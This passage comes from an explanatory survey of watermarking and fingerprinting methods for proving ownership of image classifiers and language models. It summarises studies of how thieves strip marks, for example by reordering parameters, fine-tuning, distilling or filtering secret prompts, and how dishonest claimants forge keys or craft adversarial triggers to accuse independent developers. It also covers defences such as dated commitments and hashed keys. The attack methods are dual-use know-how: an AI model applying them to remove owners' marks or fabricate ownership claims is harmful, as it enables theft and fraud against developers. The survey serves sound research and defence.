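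Adding dummy neurons to a layer can also defeat a watermark. Yan and colleagues used them against nine watermarks, all of which select the marked parameters by position. Even the crudest version, which adds neurons whose incoming or outgoing parameters are zero, enlarges the layer, so a key with 576 columns no longer fits. Less conspicuous dummy neurons reduced readings of all nine watermarks to the level of guessing.

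The researchers also wrote a procedure for finding and removing the extra units. It restored the marks only when the examiner could compare the model with the original marked one. A claimant should easily meet this condition, since it should have kept its own model, but the assessor must confirm that the file is the original. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) reports fuller recovery. In five tests on the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, obfuscation cut the share of matching bits to between 45 and 52 per cent, and recovery brought it back to 100 per cent each time. For five other schemes, the share after recovery was 96.9 per cent or higher.

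Undoing a thief's reordering can produce a false match, because the examiner chooses which order to use. In the picture network, the 576 numbers in w form 64 blocks of nine, one for each filter in the preceding layer, and the blocks can stand in 64!, or about 1.3 × 10^89, different orders. Since there are only about 1.2 × 10^77 possible strings of 256 bits, about 10^12 of the orderings of an unrelated model's parameters should give the claimant's exact string by chance. Finding one might take an impossibly long search, but finding an ordering that matches suspiciously well would be far easier. The examiner should therefore settle the order without using the key, preferably from parameters that don't carry the mark, and run the same procedure on independent models.

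Liu and colleagues align the suspect model with the unmarked original. This is safer because aligning with a model that has no mark can't introduce one. They first cancel any rescaling, then use the table that turns word fragments into numbers to find how the lists of numbers passed between layers have been rotated. Next, they match the attention heads by comparing products such as QKᵀ and fit any remaining mixing within each head. After common rewritings of this kind, the estimates were still at least 0.996 for additions the copy contained and at most 0.001 for the others.

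A suspect that lines up this well with the claimant's original is already likely to be a relative, but the mark can help tell relatives apart. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two tax-model companies, had both fine-tuned the same public model. Their parameters would line up whether or not Birch had copied Alder's model. But if Alder had marked its own version, the mark would appear in Birch's model only if Birch's parameters were derived from Alder's.

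Another way to withstand reordering is to put the mark in something that rewriting the parameters does not change. SEAL does this in part. Adding or reordering units inside a layer does not change the numbers that the layer passes on, so an examiner would still find the facts pointing in the right directions. Reordering the passed-on numbers would stop the examiner from reading the mark until someone undid the reordering, and Dai and colleagues do not report trying this. The invariant-based watermark from 2025 goes further and builds its mark from quantities that stay the same under reordering, rescaling and mixing by invertible matrices. Dai and colleagues say it can hold many bits, but rate it as neither harmless to the model nor robust against attacks. They were promoting a competing method, so that rating needs independent confirmation.

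### Attackers who know the method

A thief who has read the research knows roughly where to look for a watermark. Dai and colleagues simulated a thief who knew which layers SEAL had edited and fine-tuned only those, and they still recovered every bit of the watermark from the parameters. The simulated thief did not know the chosen facts or directions, which is realistic if the developer keeps them secret, but the attack consisted only of fine-tuning.

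Liu and colleagues ran an equivalent test on PPMoE, with an attacker who understood the scheme, guessed at the secret phrases and retrained the router to ignore them. The owner could still read the whole mark, but the test was weaker than it looks because the mark is in the attention parameters, which the attacker left untouched. The researchers also do not report an attack by customers who subtract one marked copy from another. The difference would show exactly which parameters carry the marks, and it might help the customers remove the marks instead of averaging them.

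None of the three studies therefore shows what a skilled thief with plenty of computing power could do, but they do show that a thief who doesn't know about the watermark would not erase it by accident through quantisation or moderate fine-tuning.

A surviving mark is also weak evidence of which party had the model first. Zhang, Xu and Zhu wrote twelve marks with different keys into one model and could read all of them. They state that their method does not recover the order in which the marks were added, so a thief could add its own mark and present it in court.

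### Getting to see the parameters

All these methods require access to the suspect model's parameters, so they face the same obstacle as comparing two parameter files. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, notes that such a watermark may be of little use when the thief runs the stolen model as a service.

Because the owner usually needs the suspect model's parameters to look for the mark, researchers tend to divide the work into two stages. Yan and colleagues describe an owner who first gathers evidence through queries and then gets access to the parameters with the help of law enforcement. Liu and colleagues likewise expect the owner to get the parameters through court-ordered disclosure or by buying a leaked copy. If the suspect model is run privately, the owner therefore needs other grounds for suspicion before it can look for the mark. The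 SEAL and PPMoE marks can also be read through queries, although SEAL's method requires the service to reveal the model's scores for particular word fragments as well as its text.

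## Watermarks that show in the model's answers

A claimant who can only send queries to the suspect model needs a mark that shows in its answers. Disguises that leave every answer unchanged, such as reordering units, do not affect the mark. But further training can change the model's behaviour, and whoever runs the model can filter its queries and answers.

### Secret inputs with chosen answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, marked models that sort photographs into categories. They collected 100 abstract pictures, assigned each one a category at random (one was labeled "automobile") and trained the model on them along with its ordinary photographs. These secret pictures are called the trigger set. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 pictures and counts how often it gives the assigned category.

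The marked models gave the assigned category for all 100 trigger pictures. With ten categories, an unmarked model did so for 7 of them. It classified 93.4 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and a marked model classified 93.8 per cent correctly.

Seven is close to what chance predicts. An unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching each of the 100 triggers, so it should match 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. It would match at least 20 about once in 500 tries, and at least 30 about once in 40 million.

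These figures hold for any unrelated model if the claimant drew each trigger's category separately and at random, but not if the triggers share a category. A model that has learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle does not sort unfamiliar pictures evenly among them, and might label most abstract pictures "bird". If the claimant had chosen "bird" for all 100, this unrelated model could match 60 of them, and adding more pictures wouldn't lower that rate. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the triggers of nine other schemes on unmarked models. With ten categories, the match rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 18.6 per cent, and the highest came from a scheme that uses pictures unrelated to the model's task. An assessor should therefore also try the triggers on unmarked control models that do the same job as the suspect.

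Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models for as long as the original training had taken. Models that had learned the triggers from the start kept nearly all of them, but models that had learned them only after ordinary training sometimes lost many, especially when the researchers replaced the last layer and retrained the whole model. When they added a second trigger set to a marked model, as a thief might, fine-tuning weakened the second set and left the first intact. That could help show which mark came first, but only if the second party added its mark to a finished model.

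### Why further training can erase a trigger set

Later tests were much less favourable. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, put triggers like those of Adi and colleagues into ten-category models, then fine-tuned or distilled them. At a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of unmarked models, the triggers identified only 20 per cent of the altered marked ones. The fine-tuning probably moved the parameters by different amounts in the two studies.

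Hu and colleagues use information theory to explain the weakness. Because abstract pictures have nothing in common with the photographs the model is meant to classify, there must be another model that classifies photographs equally well and has no trace of the watermark. A thief who found that model would remove the watermark without losing any accuracy. The proof doesn't show that such a model is easy to find, but their experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often produces something close to it.

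The obvious repair is to make triggers out of ordinary photographs, such as a rotated picture of a cat. The trouble is that the model gives only one category per picture. Hu and colleagues prove that

information left for the mark ≤ log₂ C − information about the true category

where C is the number of categories. Ten categories allow log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per answer. If the answer always conveys the true category, it uses all 3.32 bits and the mark gets none. Put more simply, the model can answer "cat" or it can give the secret answer, but it can't do both.

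They tried this with 250 rotated photographs from one category. When every trigger had the same wrong answer, the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.8 to 82.5 per cent. When the wrong answers were random, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but the match rate fell from 92 per cent to 16 per cent after fine-tuning and to 13 per cent after distillation. Their own method avoids the limit by hiding the mark in the probabilities of the model's top few answers. It detected 99.5 per cent of marked models on average and reduced performance by at most 0.3 per cent, but it works only on services that reveal those probabilities.

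DeepTracer needs only the category that a model outputs to detect its mark. Yang and colleagues argue that a large network handles strange triggers in a separate region from ordinary pictures. A rival who distils the model sends it mostly ordinary pictures, so the copy never learns what the separate region does. DeepTracer therefore builds each trigger from four ordinary pictures, shrunk and combined into one, whose categories are far apart in the data. The secret answer is the category to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability. During training, the developer also pulls the network's internal numbers for these composites towards those for ordinary pictures of that category. A composite of four things has no single right answer, which may be why the mark changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

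In one test, the rival sent the marked ten-category model a collection of other pictures and trained a new model on the replies. The new model matched 98.8 per cent of the triggers when it learned from the marked model's probabilities, and 74.7 per cent when it learned only from its chosen categories. For abstract pictures the figures were 43.8 and 25.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues treat any model that matches more than 20 per cent of the triggers as a copy. Their lowest result for DeepTracer was 31.5 per cent, on a copy that classified only 14 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and was probably too inaccurate to justify a lawsuit.

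They also report that unmarked models matched none of the triggers, but this is partly because they discarded every trigger that an unmarked model matched. An assessor would want to see the same result on unmarked models that were not used to choose the triggers. The figures also come from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories, so they are weak evidence about language models that write free text.

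A watermark that survives distillation lets a claimant detect more kinds of copying, but a match is weaker evidence of which kind occurred. The suspect model may contain the claimant's parameters, or it may only have learned from the answers of the claimant's model. An assessor who gets the suspect model's parameter file can tell these apart by comparing parameters.

### Secret prompts for language models

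The same idea applies to language models. *Instructional Fingerprinting*, which *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) credits as the pioneer of this approach, trains a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. Language models have so many possible replies that an unrelated model should almost never produce an unusual secret reply, so a few prompt-reply pairs can be enough evidence. Chain & Hash uses ten prompts and a cryptographic hash to choose each reply from a list of 256, which makes it harder to invent pairs after the fact. It counts two matches as proof. Even an unmarked model that always replied with a random item from the list would match two or more in only about one in 1,500 tests.

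*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks specialised models for medicine, finance or law without any training. In the table that turns word fragments into numbers, it replaces a rare fragment's row with a slightly altered copy of a common word's row, so the model treats the two as nearly the same. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it the same question twice, once with the common word and once with the rare fragment, and sees whether the answers agree.

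Evidence is mixed on how well secret prompts survive ordinary changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the parameter changes for such a mark from a text description, reports that its secret prompts still worked after quantisation and mostly survived fine-tuning on two standard datasets. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *The Shape of Ownership*, where they rebuilt *Instructional Fingerprinting* with eight secret prompts in three models. After 4-bit quantisation, all eight prompts worked in one model, two in another and none in the third. When another model reworded the prompts before they were submitted, none worked in any of the three.

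### A hidden sentence pattern

Sun and colleagues developed PROSE, which marks the way a model phrases the conclusion of an answer and doesn't rely on exact words. The developer writes four secret patterns for a subject such as school mathematics. One pattern relates a calculation to its result, so it could match "adding the prices gives a total of 42" or a reworded version with another number. The detector reduces the last sentence of an answer to a diagram of who or what does what to what, ignoring the particular words and numbers, and checks it against the four patterns.

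To insert the mark, the researchers had another language model write 500 mathematics answers that ended in these patterns. They discarded any that missed the pattern, added 500 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. The owner can then test a suspect model with mathematics questions that look like those of an ordinary customer. When the detector checked 100 answers from each of three marked models, it found a pattern in 98, 100 and 96 of them. It found none in 300 answers from unmarked models, or in 500 answers by a marked model to questions on other subjects.

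One hit proves little, because an unmarked model may end an answer that way by accident. The number of hits needed is

threshold = M·p₀ + √((M/2) · ln(1/α)), rounded up

where M is the number of queries, p₀ is the highest rate at which unmarked models trip the detector, and α is the false positive rate that the assessor will tolerate. The first term is the number of accidental hits to expect and the second is a margin for bad luck. Suppose that unmarked models trip the detector at most 5 per cent of the time, the assessor sends 200 queries, and the tolerated false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. The first term is 200 × 0.05 = 10 and the second is √(100 × 6.91) = 26.3. Together they make 36.3 hits, or 18.1 per cent of the queries, so the suspect must give at least 37.

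Sun and colleagues had seen no accidental hits, but they set p₀ to 2.95 per cent rather than zero, because a detector that wrongly fires on 2.95 per cent of answers would still produce no hits in 100 answers about one time in 20. With 100 queries, this gives a threshold of 22.

The formula is conservative. If accidental hits are independent, an exact calculation for the 200-query example requires only 22 hits instead of 37. But neither threshold protects a developer whose own model happens to write this way. If Birch had trained its own model and 30 per cent of its answers ended in one of Alder's patterns, the model would score about 60 hits out of 200 and be wrongly identified as stolen. The value of p₀ must therefore come from control models that resemble the suspect, and three models from two families are a small sample.

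Sun and colleagues compared PROSE with five earlier schemes after fine-tuning and after distillation. They fine-tuned each marked model on four datasets, one at a time. For distillation, they trained another model on 1,000 examples, 5 to 80 per cent of which were the marked model's answers to mathematics questions.

| What the claimant looks for | Detected after fine-tuning (of 4) | Detected after distillation (of 6) |
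|---|---|---|
| One of 8 secret replies | 3 | 0 |
| Two of 10 secret replies | 2 | 0 |
| Enough of 1,024 secret replies | 0 | 0 |
| A secret relation between turns of a conversation | 4 | 0 |
| Unusual word choice in mathematics answers | 1 | 0 |
| PROSE's sentence patterns | 4 | 6 |

The researchers built the rival watermarks themselves, with their own training settings, so those watermarks might perform better if their inventors trained them. None of the 1,000 examples contained a secret prompt, which explains the distillation results for secret replies.

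PROSE spread to the new model even when only 50 of the 1,000 examples were mathematics answers. The model then gave 57 hits out of 100, and about 90 with larger shares. The researchers further trained an existing model, so the test doesn't show what would happen to one trained from random parameters. If Alder's customers post its model's answers online and Birch trains on text gathered from the web, Birch's model could pick up the mark without anyone at Birch having queried Alder's model. How likely this is depends on how much of Birch's data came from Alder, and 5 per cent would be a very large share of a whole training collection. A match therefore can't show how Birch's model acquired the mark without support from access records or a parameter comparison.

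### Marks carried by ordinary text

A mark can also appear as a slight preference for certain words. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, examined a scheme that puts such a preference into a model's French. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text select a quarter of all word fragments, and training makes the model slightly more likely to use them. The owner counts these favoured fragments in the suspect's answers and calculates

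z = (N − 0.25L) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × L)

where L is the number of fragments and N is how many were favoured ones. In 200 fragments an unmarked model should use about 50. If the suspect uses 65, z is 2.4, which chance alone would produce about once in 140 tries. If it keeps up the same rate over 2,000 fragments, z is 7.7 and the probability is about 5 in 10¹⁵. The owner must count repeated phrases only once, or a model that keeps using the same expression would appear to supply new evidence each time.

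The French watermark's inventors had reported that it did the model little harm. Hwang and colleagues confirmed that the model's score on French tests fell only from 64 to 61 per cent. On 500 story-writing prompts, however, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the average score given by another language model fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Halving the strength of the preference still left perplexity more than twice as high as without the watermark, and halving it again made the watermark too faint to detect reliably. Since an owner can pool many answers, the researchers suggest favouring a fragment only when the model already scores it almost as high as its first choice. Across several models, this gave better text for the same detectability.

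Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, designed a word-preference mark for models whose parameters are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can choose the software that runs it, so the mark has to be in the parameters. OpenStamp puts it in W, the table that turns the list of numbers h into scores for the possible next fragments in the model's last step. The developer publishes W + ΔW instead of W, and the scores become

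(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

The extra term raises the scores of fragments on certain secret lists. There are many lists, and h, which reflects the text so far, determines which ones apply. The developer builds ΔW so that passages with similar meanings raise the scores of similar fragments, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing.

To test a text, the developer calculates how probable each fragment is with the mark and without it, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages the logarithms over the text. A fragment with a probability of 0.25 with the mark and 0.20 without it contributes ln 1.25 = 0.22. A fragment whose probability the mark lowers from 0.40 to 0.36 contributes −0.11. Marked text tends to have a higher average than unmarked text.

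Bakshi and colleagues detected essentially all the marked passages from two models of 7 billion parameters, using passages of about 200 fragments and a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human-written text. Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits made no difference, but fine-tuning did. After they trained the marked models to follow instructions, detection stayed at almost 100 per cent in news-style text. It fell to 70 per cent for Llama 2 and 45 per cent for Mistral in answers to instructions, which are mostly what a thief's chatbot would produce.

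Pooling answers can make up for much of this. If an assessor collects 20 answers from a fine-tuned copy of the marked Llama 2, about 14 should trip the detector. If an unmarked model trips it on 1 per cent of answers, four or more of 20 answers would trip it only about once in 23,000 tries. But the 1 per cent figure comes from human-written text, and Bakshi and colleagues say that the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source, so their method gives no p-value. To accuse another developer, the assessor needs the false positive rate on answers from independent models.

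The mark was hard to remove by replacing the last table. After the researchers trained a new table from scratch on 800 million word fragments, the model's perplexity was still 352, against 15 for the marked version. The developer has to keep the original W private, because anyone who has it can subtract it from the published table to get ΔW. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked parameters are already public, and an assessor who receives W must keep it confidential.

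### Operators who try to hide the mark

Any user might fine-tune or quantise a model. An operator who knows about watermarks can do more to the model, and has a strong reason to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes for language models against an operator who has the parameter file and knows how the scheme works but not its secrets. The operator must also keep the service useful to customers.

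Every secret query failed for eight of the ten schemes, and 94 and 65 per cent failed for the other two. In one case that the researchers describe in detail, hiding all the secret replies reduced the model's performance on four standard tests by less than 5 per cent.

The operator succeeded because the schemes leave signs that an operator can detect. Some secret prompts look nothing like normal requests, so the operator can refuse them. A model also gives a memorised reply with unusual confidence, which lets the operator pick out that reply and change it. Nasery and colleagues point out that the owner can't fix this by training the reply in less firmly, because ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it sooner. The word-preference scheme did best, with 35 per cent of its queries still working. However, its mark also appeared in about 35 per cent of the texts that the model wrote outside the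 chosen subject, which gave the operator material for learning the preference.

If 94 per cent of the secret pairs of prompts and replies fail, about one in 16 still works, and a single long, improbable secret reply may be enough to convince an assessor. If every pair fails, there is nothing left to find. Refusing strange prompts isn't a sign of theft, since similar filters protect models against attempts to get round their safety rules.

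PROSE and OpenStamp appeared after this study, and only their inventors have tested them against determined opponents. Sun and colleagues say that an operator who worked out some of the watermarks' patterns might be able to filter or rewrite them. An assessor with a court order could avoid the filters by running the model directly, but that wouldn't help if the operator had already removed the watermark through further training.

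Another response is to make the test queries look ordinary. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fine-tunes the model on 100 normal news texts instead of teaching it secret replies. A model that has memorised a passage tends to give it a higher probability than slightly reworded versions. The owner measures this difference in the suspect model and in a reference model that has learned from similar texts, then compares the two. With a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of unseen texts, the test recognised between 97 and 100 per cent of the memorised ones. The queries would be hard to filter because their perplexity was lower than that of normal questions, whereas the prompts in *Instructional Fingerprinting* had a perplexity up to 22 times higher.

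The operator can still block this test by not revealing probabilities. The texts also came from public collections that other developers may have trained on, so a model that has memorised them was not necessarily stolen. A real claimant should use texts that nobody else has.

### What a mark costs its owner

Testing a model with a trigger set reveals the secret inputs, and Adi and colleagues note that anyone who sees them can train the model to answer them differently. They don't regard this as a serious problem when a judge or another trusted party does the checking. For repeated use, they suggest preparing several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, although a model can hold only a limited number before its accuracy drops. They also describe a cryptographic proof that the triggers work, which the owner can give without disclosing them. PROSE's questions reveal less because each one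 looks like an everyday request, but Sun and colleagues warn that someone who watched many tests over a long period might infer the patterns.

The owner's own model also keeps the inserted behaviour. A model with the French mark can do well on multiple-choice tests even though its writing is much worse, so test scores alone can't establish that a mark is harmless. Sun and colleagues checked PROSE on six tests of 100 questions each. The marked models scored 4 or 5 points higher on average than the original. But with so few questions, a single test can easily be off by 5 points in either direction, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

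A model with a trigger set is deliberately trained to give wrong answers to certain inputs, whoever supplies them. That matters little when the triggers are abstract pictures that only the owner has, but it could matter more for VertMark, whose triggers are real fragments from the model's own field. Cheng and colleagues choose fragments that each make up between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the specialised text, or 10 to 100 in every million fragments. They report a negligible effect on performance, but if one of those fragments were part of a rare medicine's name, a marked medical model could misread a genuine question about it.

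## False ownership claims and the records that guard against them

A successful watermark test shows that a model matches a key, but not who put the mark there or whether anyone did. A dishonest claimant can fit a key to an existing model, add a mark to a model it has stolen, or craft inputs that make independent models look like copies.

### Fitting a key to someone else's model

A claimant can fit a random key to an unmarked model by flipping some of the key's rows. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, did much the same by training a key to match a randomly chosen false watermark while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The false key matched every bit of the watermark on two earlier schemes, including Uchida and colleagues'.

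*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forger may not need to adjust anything. It watermarks spiking networks, whose units build up a charge and fire when it passes a threshold. The watermark stores each bit in one unit's charge at one moment while the model processes a secret input. A charge above the threshold counts as 1 and a charge below it as 0. The key consists of the secret input, the unit and moment for each bit, and the bit values.

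In one test, researchers played a dishonest claimant who had access to a small unmarked model and needed to match 22 of 32 bits. By adjusting only the secret input, the claimant matched 18. When the claimant could also choose the positions and bit values, matching all 32 was guaranteed, because the claimant could record which units fired and use them as the key. An honest random key would match all 32 about once in 4 billion tries. The claimant used the same method to pass another part of the test, which reads bits from the model's outputs.

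### Adding a mark to a stolen model

A thief who can alter the model can add a new watermark instead of looking for a key that fits. If Birch steals Alder's watermarked tax model and trains its own watermark into the copy, both marks may be readable, like LineageMark's twelve, without showing which came first. When Riaño and colleagues added a second mark to a language model with 215 million parameters, the original mark read exactly as before.

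Adding a mark can also erase the earlier one. Yao and colleagues trained a new mark into image classifiers that already had one, giving the new mark up to 1,000 times the original's weight in training. In one test at the highest weight, every bit of the new mark was readable. With the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, 54 per cent of the original bits still matched, and with two others, 50 and 59 per cent did. Guessing would match 50 per cent. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed.

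Yao and colleagues argue that if the original mark survives, the owner can prove its case with a copy of the model from before the theft. That copy contains only the owner's mark, and the thief can't produce a copy that contains only the thief's mark. But if the thief fits a key to the stolen file without changing the parameters, the key also matches the owner's copy, because both files hold the same parameters. And if the thief has erased the original mark, each party can produce a model with only its own mark.

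### Accusing an independent developer

A false claim doesn't require access to the accused developer's model. Changes to a picture that are hardly visible to a person can make an image classifier choose the wrong category, and the same altered picture often fools other classifiers that do the same job. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) filled trigger sets with them. The claimant's own model then gives the wrong answers listed in the trigger set, as a watermarked model should, but so do the models of honest competitors.

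They tested six schemes:

- the trigger pictures of Adi and colleagues
- EWE, which ties its triggers to features that the model needs for ordinary pictures
- a scheme by Li and colleagues whose triggers look like ordinary pictures
- DAWN, which answers a few customer queries wrongly and later uses those queries as triggers
- a fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues, made of inputs that should fool the owner's model and its copies but no independent model
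- dataset inference, which checks whether the suspect treats the owner's training data differently from other data

To make the false triggers, the claimant trained its own model and between two and ten others on the same kind of pictures. It then altered 100 pictures in small steps. Each step increased

error of the claimant's model + average error of the other models

without moving any pixel by more than 16, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. EWE and DAWN require a particular wrong answer, so for them the steps pushed the models towards that answer. Dataset inference has no wrong answers to match, so the claimant altered pictures from its own training data until models classified them with unusual ease.

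The table gives the percentage of triggers that an independent model matched, with the threshold for calling it stolen in brackets. The threshold is halfway between the scores of independent models and known copies on honest triggers. For dataset inference, the figures are effect sizes instead. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public image datasets. In those tests, the suspect model had a different architecture from the claimant's model and was trained on different images. Rekognition is Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, whose architecture and training data the researchers did not know.

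| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 (29.0) | 72.6 (23.5) | 68.4 (42.4) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9) | 87.6 (37.5) | 68.0 (2.9) |
| Li and colleagues | 94.3 (61.5) | 72.6 (65.0) | 68.4 (55.5) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5) | 87.6 (42.5) | 68.0 (26.0) |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 (57.5) | 72.6 (30.0) | 68.4 (28.5) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4) | 100 (69.6) | 99.9 (14.1) |

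The independent model scored above the threshold in all 18 cases. It also exceeded a stricter threshold, the lowest score of any known copy, in 15 of them. The scores are averages over five runs against one suspect per column, so they don't measure what share of honest developers a claimant could accuse.

The fraud also takes little computing time. Making the triggers took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and training each extra model took between 11 and 68 minutes. Even a claimant with a less accurate model could succeed. On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose model was right 75 per cent of the time could beat the thresholds in the table against a suspect model that was right 86 per cent of the time.

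All of these were image models, and the claimant had pictures similar to the suspect's training data. Liu and colleagues note that developers who train on rare or private data may be harder to accuse falsely. But the claimant never examined the suspect model, so the claimant could have prepared the triggers before that model existed.

### Fixing the key in advance

A commitment prevents a claimant from choosing its key after seeing the suspect model. Before releasing a model, the owner combines the evidence it may need later into a single hash. The version in *MeMark* is, in outline,

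c = H(label, K, owner, release, H(model file))

H is the hash function SHA-256, K is the key, and the label is a fixed piece of text that identifies the method. The owner sends the hash c to an independent time-stamping service and keeps K secret. In a dispute, the owner reveals all the inputs to c. The assessor recomputes the hash, checks its date and tests K on the suspect model. The owner can't substitute another key, because the hash would no longer match. Nobody can work out K from c if K contains enough randomness, which Riaño and colleagues put at 128 bits or more.

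If someone fits a key to a published model, the key's commitment will be dated after the model's release, so the assessor can reject it. The dates can also settle a dispute over two marks, since Birch could not have registered a key for Alder's model before obtaining the model. But they help Alder only if it registered its own key before Birch did. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a time-stamped commitment.

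A dishonest claimant could also register a huge number of keys and later reveal whichever one matches a competitor's model. Riaño and colleagues mention this risk but don't measure it. For their largest model, they require 51 of 64 bits to match. None of 30,000 random keys met that threshold, and the calculated chance is about one in a million per key. Someone who registered a million keys would therefore have about a 60 per cent chance of matching any given competitor's model. Checking that the key also matches the claimant's own model wouldn't help, because the claimant can fit all million keys to that model. The assessor can ask how many keys the claimant has registered, but a longer mark protects better because it can make a chance match very unlikely even for someone with a huge number of keys.

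Dated commitments don't stop a claimant who crafts triggers that work on many models. Liu and colleagues assumed a dated commitment in their experiments, and the false claims still succeeded.

### NeuralMark's hashed filter

NeuralMark, the scheme that Yao and colleagues propose, makes it practically impossible to search for a key that fits, even when nobody has recorded a date. As in the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, each bit is the sign of a sum of parameters multiplied by numbers from a key. But the owner does not choose the bits. It draws a random key K and computes the watermark from it:

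b = H(K)

Here H is the hash function SHAKE-256, and b has 256 bits.

The watermark also determines which parameters carry it. The owner lines up copies of b along a layer's parameters and selects those that line up with a 1. The owner then repeats this on the selected parameters, for four rounds in the image experiments. The owner averages the remaining parameters in groups and trains the model until multiplying those averages by K gives numbers whose signs encode b.

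Suppose a layer has 16 parameters, the owner's watermark is 1010 and a thief's is 0110. In the first round, the owner keeps parameters 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the thief keeps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so they share four. After the second round, the owner has 1, 5, 9 and 13, the thief has 3, 6, 11 and 14, and they share none. The thief can now train their own watermark into the layer with little direct effect on the parameters that hold the owner's.

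To forge a key for the older scheme, an attacker can adjust it slightly, check whether the match has improved and continue. With NeuralMark, the smallest change to K produces an unrelated b, which also selects different parameters. The attacker can therefore only guess. Yao and colleagues accept a claim only if b is the hash of K and at least 88.29 per cent of the bits match, which means 227 of 256. The chance that a guess passes is

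Σ C(256, i) / 2^256 for i from 0 to 29 < 2^−128

where i is the number of wrong bits. That is less than one in 3 × 10^38. Someone who tried a billion keys a second for a billion years would make only about 3 × 10^25 guesses.

The hash has to select the parameters as well as the bits. If claimants could pick the parameters themselves, a forger could use a key that reads one parameter per bit, compute the key's hash, and then pick parameters whose signs already match the bits of that hash.

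In the overwriting tests, NeuralMark kept every bit of the original mark even when the new mark had 1,000 times the weight. Raising the learning rate did more damage. In a classifier retrained for a new task, 96.5 per cent of the bits still matched at a learning rate of 0.01, but only 60.5 per cent did at 0.1. At the higher rate, accuracy had also fallen from about 72 to 52 per cent, so a thief would have ruined the model too.

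A thief can still draw their own key, compute the hash and train the result into the stolen model, and then both their mark and the owner's will pass the test. But NeuralMark makes the owner's earlier copy much better evidence, because the thief can't fit a key to it. The filter selects parameters by position, so like the older schemes it is vulnerable to reordering, which the researchers did not test.

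Hashing doesn't protect against crafted triggers. DAWN uses a secret key and a hash to choose the wrong answer for each trigger, but Liu and colleagues defeated it by altering each picture until the models gave that answer. The hash still assigned the same wrong answer to more than 88 per cent of the altered pictures, and a claimant could discard the others.

### Triggers that the assessor checks or chooses

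The most direct defence against crafted triggers is for the assessor to train several control models and reject the claim if the triggers mark them as stolen too. This works only alongside a dated commitment, because a claimant could otherwise query the suspect model and craft inputs that fool it but not the controls. A claimant who files many claims might also learn enough about the control models to craft triggers that pass the check, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

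The assessor could instead choose the triggers. For a watermark, it would have to do this before the developer trains the mark into the model, so every developer would need the assessor's help with every model, although few models are ever disputed. For a fingerprint such as that of Lukas and colleagues, the owner doesn't train the triggers into the model, so the assessor can wait until a dispute begins, and the owner has to commit only to the model in advance. This approach doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers, or for dataset inference, because a claimant can tamper with its training data beforehand.

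Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the independent model's match with the false triggers fell from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, still above the 29 per cent threshold for the scheme by Adi and colleagues. The model's accuracy fell by about 3 points, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

Public-key cryptography can link a claim to a particular party. The owner signs its commitment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A thief who copies the commitment can't sign it in the owner's name, but could sign its own commitment, so a signature doesn't prevent any of the three frauds. The public also can't read the mark from the signature, because that still requires the secret watermark key.

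Revealing that key helps an attacker remove the mark, just as revealing a trigger set does. When Riaño and colleagues gave an attacker part of a key, the attacker could flip every bit it knew about, but the other bits stayed intact.

### Training records as proof

A training record documents how a model got its parameters, and someone who steals only the finished file doesn't have one. An accused developer can also use such a record as evidence that it developed its model independently, as Upstage did when it answered Sionic AI with its logs and checkpoints.

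Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, define a record as the method for setting the starting parameters, the training programs, the saved checkpoints and the data for each stage. An honest record satisfies

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ + T(Mᵢ, Dᵢ) + zᵢ

Mᵢ is a checkpoint, Dᵢ is the data the developer used next, T is the change the training program makes, and zᵢ is a small error that arises because graphics processors don't give exactly the same result every time.

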